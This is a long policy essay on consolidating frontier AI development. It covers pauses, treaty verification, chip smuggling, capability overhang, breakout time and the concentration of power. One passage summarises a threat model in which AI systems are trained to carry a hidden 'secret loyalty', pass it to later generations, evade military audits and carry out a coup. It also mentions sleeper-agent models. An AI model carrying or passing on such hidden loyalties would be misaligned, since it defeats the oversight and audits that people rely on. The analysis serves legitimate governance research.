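Embedded evaluators might not be able to stop a company from training a model. In Amodei's description, they verify practices, report incidents and help assess alignment, but he does not give them a veto over training. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company could also send its evaluators away, though its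 rivals would probably take that as a sign it was about to break the agreement.

### One company pausing, or all of them

Most of the pauses in 2026 were decisions by single companies. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight. By contrast, Amodei says no security incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay.

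He called a six-week delay very substantial, given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The typical lead on Epoch's index is seven weeks, so such a delay could erase almost all of it.

A pause by one company also does little to reduce the risk from the others' attempts. If one of the five developers in the earlier example used a pause to halve its own 5% risk, the total would fall only from 22.6% to 20.6%. If all five did the same, the total would fall to 11.9%, and none would fall behind the others.

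Other companies may still copy one company's restraint. Amodei says that when new recruits tell other employers they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, those employers become much more interested in that practice. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators soon after Anthropic made the same promise. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than losing six weeks of training, so this is weak evidence that companies would copy a delay.

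If all the American companies paused together, they would gain a limited amount of time. China's average lag of seven months is shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer American advances to learn from, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to hold them back. If they did not slow down, the second of his three steps could not provide all the time he wants without the third.

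Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that only the first reason depends on who else pauses, and asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

The terms for restarting after a pause may matter as much as which companies join it. If the pause ends on a fixed date, every company can still make its planned attempt later. Some of those attempts might never happen if the pause ends only when independent evaluators accept a safety case, but none of the companies has yet agreed to let outsiders make that decision.

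## Which attempts would remain outside a consolidation regime?

None of the arrangements described so far would cover every developer. No Chinese company signed the White House Accord, an American national project would have no power over foreign developers, and MacAskill's international project would start with nine countries. An outside attempt is a critical attempt by a developer that the regime does not cover or has not detected. It could come from a foreign state or company that never joined, a member that secretly cheats, or criminals and other small groups.

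### Foreign states and companies that never join

A country that stays out of the regime has little reason to hide its attempts. Its companies can build large data centres openly and advertise their models, so other governments will usually know that an attempt is coming, though stopping it is harder. China already has the many advanced chips, the electricity and the experienced staff that a frontier attempt takes, but few other countries could assemble them quickly.

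The most recent measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. They don't compare Chinese models with American ones, but many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier in long simulated attacks. AISI warns against applying these results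 to other abilities. The gap may not be shrinking steadily, since in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different cyber index.

Aaron Scher, who made the urn argument, later worked with Abecassis and other colleagues at MIRI on a draft treaty to cover the whole world, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching today's frontier. If the danger point lies well beyond it, an outsider would have to go the rest of the way without a leader to copy.

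### Smuggled chips

The main peaceful way to slow a country that refuses to join is to deny it chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been getting around the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and about 3% of the world's.

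Epoch reached this figure in two ways:

1. It added up the chips that smugglers had allegedly diverted, according to indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that investigators had noticed about a quarter of the total. This gave a median of about 530,000.
2. It multiplied the estimated number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sold, then allowed for chips that never passed through a dealer. This gave about 700,000.

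The final figure comes from averaging random draws from the two estimates. The detection rate, which Epoch puts between 10% and 80%, matters most to the first method.

Other estimates are lower but broadly compatible. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. These estimates are not fully independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. The ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS one, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, although trade records can disagree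 for innocent reasons.

Epoch's figures imply that China has roughly 9% of the world's AI computing power, so the controls have probably limited how many large training runs its companies can do. Such runs are still possible, however. One percent of the smuggled chips, running together at half their top speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six months. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permit.

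### What MIRI's agreement would require

MIRI's draft would halt frontier AI development everywhere. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would run it from day to day. But a single international project would need much the same arrangements to show that nobody else was competing with it.

Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek used for a model it released in 2024. They would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that it used only methods on an approved list.

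To enforce these limits, members would register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and list their locations and serial numbers. Inspectors would then monitor how the chips were used. Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

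Members would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, interview researchers who used to do such work, and track where they work now. Whistleblowers would be entitled to protection, including asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Monitoring a few hundred people is feasible, but tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

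The table sets out whom each measure would reach, going by the draft's terms.

| Measure | Countries that never joined | Members cheating in secret | Criminals and small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Don't apply | Apply, but reveal nothing by themselves | Apply through national law |
| Register of chip clusters | Doesn't apply | Covers companies, but a government could leave out its own chips | Covers anyone with more than 16 H100s, if the police find them |
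| Control of chip production and sales | The main peaceful check | Makes it hard to divert new chips | Makes large purchases conspicuous |
| Inspections | Only with the country's consent | A strong check, if the leading powers allow them | Little use without an address |
| Interviews and protection for informants | Could encourage defectors | Probably the best chance of discovery | Help only if a member of the group talks |

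### Members that cheat in secret

A government can hide a large weapons programme from its treaty partners for many years, as the Soviet Union did. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had no detailed inside account of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had existed.

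MIRI's draft agreement would be much harder to cheat on than the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. A secret AI project would also need thousands of chips that only a few factories can make, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can use much of the same equipment as a vaccine plant. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed mostly hidden for over fifteen years, and an AI project might need to stay hidden for only months.

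How much a government could build in secret depends on how large a cluster it could hide. Scher and colleagues give rough judgements of how hard clusters of different sizes would be to find. The training times below use their assumption that chips run at half their top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
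| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Likely to be challenging |

A government that hid only 1,000 chips could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in under two weeks, but would need about three years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the same government about 16 years. Better training methods would shorten these times, so the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips.

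Public records are better at showing who owns chips than where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but found the facilities housing only 15% of them. Epoch was looking for large, visible sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more. The paper adds that if members fully controlled the supply of new chips, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

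Electricity use is another clue to hidden clusters. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 would draw about 13 megawatts, and around 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. A state might also generate its own power. Chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so in three years the same computing power would need about a quarter of the electricity.

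*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images with suppliers' records and inspections, and checking the designs of declared data centres for hidden rooms. It says these methods would struggle to detect a well-hidden site with strong security. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that members are obeying limits on research. Some are aimed at covert projects, but the paper ranks the methods only by informal judgement.

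MIRI's draft would let members request an inspection of any suspicious site, and the host country would have to open it within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information the technical body collects, so that each can investigate the other with its own spies and satellites. A veto would also look suspicious. Still, the inspections would be most reliable against countries less likely than these two to make a critical attempt.

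### Criminals and small groups

A small group would be the hardest to detect and, for now, the least able to make a critical attempt. Training a frontier model from scratch is far beyond its capacity. With 16 H100s, it would need two years to reach even MIRI's limit.

A more realistic route would start from a published model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and nobody can recall those with public weights. MIRI's draft would therefore limit further training of such models to 10^23 FLOP, but 16 H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks without appearing on the register. The draft allows the registration cutoff to be lowered, for example to eight chips. An unregistered cluster would then need twice as long, but there would be far more owners to check.

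Using a published model is a critical attempt only if the model is near the danger point. So far none seems to be, and the larger risk is that a company later publishes a much stronger one. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, small groups could get dangerous models within months after a developer first builds one. AISI found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models barely impeded its tests. To prevent these attempts, a regime would have to stop companies from publishing such models.

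### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights does not need to train the model, so limits on training would not catch them. They would need only enough chips to run the model and perhaps adapt it. Inspectors would also find it much harder to check that nobody is using an existing AI dangerously than to check that nobody is training a new one.

By Scher's made-up numbers, a spy is less likely to steal from a single project than from at least one of three companies, by 50% to 70%. But Forethought expects a single project to attract stronger attacks. A government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them. Forethought's researchers don't know whether a merger would make theft more or less likely overall.

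China has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try after a merger, while weaker thieves might be unable to get past the defences. Suppose that with three companies, China has a 70% chance of stealing a model and each of five weaker groups has a 10% chance. On average, 1.2 outsiders would end up with a stolen model. If a merger raised China's chance to 80% but cut each weaker group's to 2%, the average would fall to 0.9, even though the most capable rival would be more likely to have a model.

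Theft would also matter more under consolidation. While companies publish models that are only months behind the frontier, stealing a frontier model puts a thief just a few months ahead of what is already public. If the regime stopped publication and the single project pulled far ahead, a thief would gain much more by stealing its weights.

### Four developers fewer, two outsiders left

Suppose again that five known developers would each make one attempt with a 5% risk, and that a regime closes four of them. Two outsiders each make an attempt with a 15% risk, because they are in a hurry and can't consult outside experts without revealing themselves. The chance that all three attempts go well is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.85, so the total risk is 31.4%. Whether the regime reduces the total risk depends on what the outsiders would have done without it.

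| Without the regime, the two outsiders would have | Risk without the regime | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Made the same attempts, at 15% each | 44.1% | 31.4% |
| Made more careful attempts, at 5% each | 30.2% | 31.4% |
| Made no attempt | 22.6% | 31.4% |

The first case fits a foreign developer that would have raced anyway. The second fits a company that the regime drives into secrecy. The third could happen if researchers from the closed companies went to work for a government that had no serious project before. The United States and other countries tried to prevent something similar in 1994, when they set up a centre to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, partly so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

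If the regime detected and stopped half of the outside attempts before they became dangerous, the total risk would fall to 18.7%, which is lower than the risk without the regime in all three cases. In the third case, the regime would have to stop more than about a third of the outside attempts to do better than leaving all five developers alone.

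## What happens if a consolidation regime collapses?

A regime that blocks nearly every outside attempt today may still collapse in five years, when its members have far more computing power than when they joined. While a regime restricts development, unused potential builds up in chips, methods and trained staff. This is called capability overhang, and developers can use it quickly once the regime ends. If they then made several years of postponed critical attempts at once, those attempts could be more dangerous than the same attempts spread over those years.

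### How an overhang builds

Chip factories can keep running under a limit on training runs, because companies still need chips to run existing models for customers. Their data centres can keep growing, and when the limit ends they can switch those chips to training. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* therefore measures an overhang by how much larger a training run the leading developers could do if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

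Suppose a regime holds the largest training run at its present size for three years and then collapses. If the computing power available for a single run grows fivefold a year, the largest possible run will be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times larger than the capped one. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest possible run will be about 16 times larger. These are upper limits, because developers would need time to connect the chips and fix the faults that appear at a new scale.

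Better methods would add to the jump. The last column assumes that researchers keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year.

| Yearly growth in potential training compute | Largest possible run after three years | Same, counting better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 125 times larger | Equivalent to 3,375 times |
| 2.5-fold | 16 times larger | Equivalent to about 420 times |

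Developers could also use the extra chips for more runs instead of larger ones. If the world could do five frontier runs at once before the restriction, fivefold growth would allow 625 runs of that size afterwards.

When attempts happen at the same time, developers also can't learn from one before starting the next. In the earlier example, where the risk started at 5% and halved after each safe attempt, five successive attempts would carry a total risk of about 9%, compared with 22.6% for five simultaneous attempts at 5% each.

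A cap on chip production would shrink the overhang most directly. If factories only replaced worn-out chips, the largest possible training run would hardly grow. Even without a cap, chip production might grow more slowly because AI developers are among the chipmakers' biggest customers, but demand for existing models would sustain some growth.

Restricting research would keep the values in the last column of the table lower. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow the improvement of methods dramatically, though caps 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier models in 2025 might slow it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts a stronger effect, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. In its illustrative forecast, AI that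 can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 if OpenAI's computing power grows more slowly. MIRI's draft treaty would ban the research itself, which would help only if inspectors could enforce the ban.

A single project that kept advancing would leave less potential unused at the frontier. If its training runs grew as fast as the supply of chips, the end of its monopoly would let other organisations attempt what it had already done, perhaps with staff who had learned how at the project. It wouldn't make a larger run possible. The other organisations' attempts would be less dangerous if the project had found a safe method and shared it.

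### Would a jump really follow a pause?

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make sudden jumps in capability more likely, and that most of the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from such jumps. A commenter who had written another essay in the same debate agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing every limit would be dangerous, but said nobody was proposing that. The commenter wanted immediate limits to lead to permanent international rules. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't guarantee that stronger rules will follow. She has a point about collapse, since a regime can end in a way its designers never proposed.

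A pause could still be worthwhile. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that would cause a catastrophe 75% of the time at full speed. If it spends 12 months on safety research and then continues at its old pace, leaving the extra chips to customers, the risk falls to 15%. If it instead resumes with its full share of the larger chip supply, the risk is 20%. The second pause also starts six weeks later, so the overhang may not explain the whole difference. The model assumes that safety research works and covers only one developer.

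In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Heninger looked for precedents by searching several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused a steady trend and progress then caught up rapidly. The closest match was the land speed record. World War II stopped progress on the record in 1939, but engineers kept improving aircraft engines. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years without quite returning to the old trend.

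He found no such jump after other restrictions. The biologists behind the Asilomar conference paused their DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them a year later under strict guidelines. Heninger thinks temporary bans tend to last or to leave other rules in place, and that investors and students lose interest in the meantime. A reader on AI Impacts' blog objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, but progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

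The naval treaties between the world wars are a better test of collapse, because rival states ended the restriction. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building most new battleships for ten years and to limit new ones to 35,000 tons. They later extended the pause, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Britain started building five battleships and Japan started the Yamato, which was nearly twice the old weight limit. Japanese engineers had begun designing it while the treaty was still in force.

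A commenter on Heninger's post proposed these treaties as an example of overhang, pointing to the huge American fleet of 1945. Heninger replied that the tonnage records were unreliable and that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. The war explains the fleet of 1945. Britain and Japan started their new battleships before the war in Europe, but they were already rearming, so the end of the treaty doesn't fully explain those ships. An AI treaty would probably also collapse at a tense time.

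The evidence gives more reason to worry about a jump when a treaty between rivals breaks down than when regulators loosen one in stages. It doesn't show that a jump is likely after every pause.

### Breakout time, from uranium to chips

Breakout means leaving a regime or breaking its rules to develop quickly. Breakout time is how long a country would then need to reach a dangerous capability, which is also the most time other countries have to stop it. In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Making a usable weapon takes longer.

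The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a nuclear weapon. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and reduced its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits about a year later.

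| Period | US officials' estimate of Iran's breakout time |
|---|---|
| Shortly before the 2015 agreement | Two to three months |
| Under the agreement | At least a year |
| In mid-2024, after it had broken down | One to two weeks |

Iran ended up closer to a bomb's worth of uranium than before the agreement, because it had installed better centrifuges and built up a stock of uranium enriched to higher levels. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and inspectors lost track of much of the stock, so later estimates are less certain.

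For AI, chips would be the equivalent of centrifuges, and a partly trained model would be something like partly enriched uranium. Barnett and Scher pose, as research questions, how long a country would need to make chips, build a data centre or reach a given capability. A rough calculation is possible if we assume that a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP to train and that the country has 100,000 H100 chips running at half their top speed.

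| What the country has at the start | What it still has to do | Rough breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model, already trained | Run it | Little or none |
| The chips, in a working data centre | Train the model | 4 months |
| The chips, in storage | Build a data centre and train the model | 8 to 16 months |
| No chips and no chip industry | Build the whole supply chain first | A decade or more |

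The third row uses building times from Finke (2026), who reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take twelve. The last row comes from MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI considered dismantling existing chips to gain that decade but chose to let people keep using today's AI.

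Chips also become more useful as methods improve. If research continued and cut the necessary computation threefold a year, the four-month training run would take just over four days after three years, and an inspector who counted only chips would not detect the change.

Even without better methods, a growing supply of chips shortens breakout time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause with one of them six months behind. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. That falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause, but not a year later.

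The countries then have to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's main example, this stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, but if the cost doubles, the countries never agree. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year US-China pause, which would need much more favorable conditions than these.

Gan chose the payoffs himself, so the dates are only illustrative. In his model, a cheating follower has overtaken the leader by the end of a 36-month pause, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first if it restarts on schedule. Cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military confrontation.

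### Withdrawal and changes of government

Most arms treaties let a member leave after giving notice. A long notice period gives the remaining members time to respond, but a short one lets a member leave quickly if an outsider is catching up. Finke recommends four months for that reason, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires twelve.

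Under the MIRI draft, a departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters, and other members could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence. This would keep breakout time long if the country complied. But a country leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips, and nobody could easily take them from the United States or China. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

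Chips could instead enforce the limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable when the first country to defect gains only a small head start. Finke describes a version in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding the keys. But the country with the chips can take them apart and try to remove the lock. As with MacAskill's kill switches, members could also threaten to withhold the keys in other disputes.

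A new government may not want to keep its predecessor's promises. Obama accepted the Iran agreement without asking the Senate to ratify it as a treaty, so Trump could leave it without asking the Senate. Ratification is a limited safeguard, though. The Senate had approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. Domestic rules can disappear even faster. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

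Finke proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. He acknowledges that developers who expect a treaty to expire on a fixed date could spend its last years preparing to expand, as Japan's naval designers did.

### A secret project comes to light

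Even if inspectors discover a secret project in time, the discovery can end the regime. Other members may restart their own programmes for fear of falling behind. In Gan's model, the threat of such restarts discourages cheating, but only if it is believable. When Gan uses the scenario's risk, an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and a rival who knows this can cheat. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

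Instead of restarting their own AI projects, members could use sanctions or sabotage against the cheat. This would avoid a general race, but it could start a war if the cheat were a great power. The evidence of cheating might also be wrong or disputed. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 while accusing the United States of breaking the terms. If an AI treaty had a 5% chance each year of ending over a mistaken accusation, the chance over ten years would be about 40%.

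### A member takes over the data centres

The host of an international project could also seize it. Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, if the United States took over its half of the data centres after the project had built AGI, it could have a trained model with no breakout time.

Even if kill switches and divided model weights protected the existing model, the host might still have the chips and expertise to train another. If the last training run had taken three months on all the project's chips, the host could repeat it in about six months on the half it held. A kill switch would prevent this only if it permanently disabled the chips, not if it just cut power that engineers could restore.

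The MIRI draft mentions putting important infrastructure in other countries, where someone could confiscate or destroy it if a member left. But a host country could also seize the data centres on its territory. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, although British and French investors owned most of the company that ran it. Britain, France and Israel invaded, then withdrew under American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal. The eight smaller founders in MacAskill's plan would have even less chance of recovering data centres from the United States.

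### Ending a restriction in stages

A working regime could release its overhang gradually instead of all at once. Finke suggests raising the training limit in steps as developers meet safety conditions. The steps have to be larger than the growth in computing power, or the overhang never shrinks.

Suppose the largest possible training run grows fivefold a year while the limit stays fixed. After three years, it would be 125 times the limit. If officials then raise the limit fivefold a year, the gap stays at 125. If they raise it tenfold a year, the gap halves each year and takes about seven years to close. With 2.5-fold growth, the same tenfold increases would close the smaller gap in about two years. Capping chip production during the restriction would therefore also make the restriction easier to end safely, but governments would have to agree to the cap before they knew how long they would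 need it.

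## How much power would consolidation concentrate, and can it be checked?

A consolidation regime that kept outsiders out and never collapsed would give very few people control of the most capable AI. This is the main reason Forethought's researchers oppose a single Western project, and the urn argument doesn't account for it.

### How a merger concentrates power

Forethought describes three mechanisms:

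1. **Rivals disappear.** The merged project has more chips, staff and money than any company it replaced. Fewer outsiders have the expertise to spot wrongdoing or a commercial reason to expose it. The project also has less reason to prove that its AI serves users and not its developers.
2. **The public gets less access to advanced AI.** Competing companies try to sell better models sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A monopolist has a much weaker incentive to do this.
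3. **The project and the government grow together.** Any frontier developer would probably work closely with the US government, but there is only one president, whose attention is limited. With fewer projects, each would be closer to the government. The project would gain state resources, and neither could check the other as well.

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post questioned the second mechanism, arguing that a monopolist can make a lot of money by selling access at high prices. One of the authors agreed, but added that the project could sell weaker models at a large markup and use its best ones to entrench its position.

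*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a lead can also grow without misconduct if economic growth keeps speeding up. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, with one six months ahead. If output doubles every 12 months, the leader's output stays about 1.4 times the follower's. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3 and then 1.5, the leader's output is about 1.4 times the follower's after a year, twice the follower's after 18 months, and nearly five times after 22.5 months.

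A merger could spread power out if it slowed the United States enough for China to keep up, because neither country could then dominate the other. Davidson and Hadshar mention this possibility but give it little weight.

### Forethought's verdict

Forethought's researchers say it is "very unclear" whether centralising Western AGI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it is "probably net bad", because concentrated power could lead to a permanent dictatorship and would leave fewer people able to influence the future. They list seven ways they could be wrong:

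- Only a single project might be able to protect its model weights well enough.
- Regulation might fail to stop dangerous racing between Western companies.
- China might speed up less than the United States in response to a merger.
- Someone might design a single project with robust checks on its power.
- AI takeover, or the spread of world-ending weapons, might be likely enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power.
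- A good single project might be politically achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects might be bad.
- Centralisation might be inevitable, which would make the question moot.

They doubt that it is inevitable. One argument for inevitability is that the first project to automate AI research could pull so far ahead that it would control everything anyway. They think governments could prevent this through outside oversight and by requiring the leader to share some of its technology.

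### How a few people could seize a country

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a merger could make a dictatorship more likely. Today anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep working and enough other people to stay out of the way. Established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

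*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government already in power can't mistreat the people from whom it recruits its soldiers and police too badly, because those forces could overthrow it or let someone else do so. The population can also revolt. AI soldiers would remove the first constraint, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew.

In Davidson and colleagues' account, a coup by the head of an AI project might go like this:

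1. The project leader replaces human researchers with AI systems that obey only the leader.
2. The leader orders those systems to give the next generation a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next.
4. The armed forces test the resulting systems, find nothing wrong and put them in charge of drones and robots.
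5. The leader orders a coup, and the machines carry it out.

The leader wouldn't need to control the whole army. Some past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, because the plotters stopped other units from intervening. A president might not need secret loyalties, since as head of the armed forces they could openly press for military AI that follows presidential orders.

No one could do this with the AI systems of April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues published their report. Researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, but their deception was basic and easy to discover. Giving a prominent model a secret loyalty would also have taken many technical staff, any of whom might have revealed it. The scenario requires AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design and hacking, and most versions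 also require militaries to rely heavily on autonomous weapons.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company could gain power over a government without planning to, if the government comes to depend on the company's AI for critical operations.

### Why hidden loyalties are harder to expose in a single project

If several companies have similar capabilities, experts at one can examine another's models, and their AI systems can monitor each other in sensitive settings. If four rivals each had an independent 50% chance of finding a secret loyalty in a model, the chance that at least one would find it is about 94%. A single project would have no rivals to examine its models, and government auditors might not know its most advanced methods for hiding a loyalty. The project could audit itself, but it would probably use its own AI systems, which might have the same secret loyalty.

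Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised supplier could not take over the whole force. This would offer much less protection if there were only one frontier project, because all the suppliers might use that project's models to design their products.

Davidson and Hadshar note that competition also has a drawback, because a chief executive in a fierce race can more easily justify moving fast and skipping the checks that would expose a secret loyalty.

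### Who could enforce the checks?

A check on a single project is useful only if somebody can still enforce it after the project has pulled far ahead.

**Market access.** Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. Forethought warns that this access would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". The project could withdraw it more easily than a company with competitors could, because it would not lose customers to rivals if it stopped selling its best model. The government would then have to enforce access, but it would also be the project's closest partner.

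**Selling weights.** A stronger version would make the project sell the weights of older models. Forethought suggests this rule for a leader that still has rivals. It would cover models trained with a tenth of the leader's effective FLOP, a measure that counts better methods as extra computation. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves threefold, such a model is about 11 months behind. This check would be hard to reverse, because buyers would keep the weights even if the project stopped selling them. But buyers could also train the models further, and some might make critical attempts of their own.

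**Weighted voting.** MacAskill's international project would require other countries' support for major decisions, but the votes would bind the United States only as long as it chose to respect them. Davidson and colleagues cite the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as an example of sharing authority between countries. It set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee on atomic weapons, and barred the United States and Britain from using the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. In 1946 Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right to refuse consent. Britain couldn't hold the United States to the agreement because the bombs and the factories were American. It built its own bomb instead and tested it in 1952.

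Under MacAskill's plan, founders would hold parts of the encrypted weights. They could enforce this check without the host's cooperation, unless the host broke the encryption or trained another model. The project's own AI might also write the encryption software, and an AI with a secret loyalty could leave a way around it.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the legislature approve appointments to the project's top positions, and that several senior people approve the riskiest decisions. They also want lawmakers from all major parties to receive information about the project. Congress could enforce these rules as long as the security forces obeyed the law. If one person controlled enough of those forces, a congressional vote might have no effect.

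Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections. They still think the protections would help, because many people would try to seize power only if it were easy. They also argue that nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have a reason to support limits now. This second argument seems most persuasive before any project has a large lead.

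### A project that only does pre-training

A more ambitious proposal, from a commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post, would limit the single project to training the base model, testing it for catastrophic risks, and doing only the later training needed for that work. More than five private companies would adapt the model, build products and sell access. This "Pre-Training Project" would have no products to sell and could not use its AI for political lobbying. Western companies would not race to do larger pre-training runs, because only the project could increase the effective computation used in pre-training.

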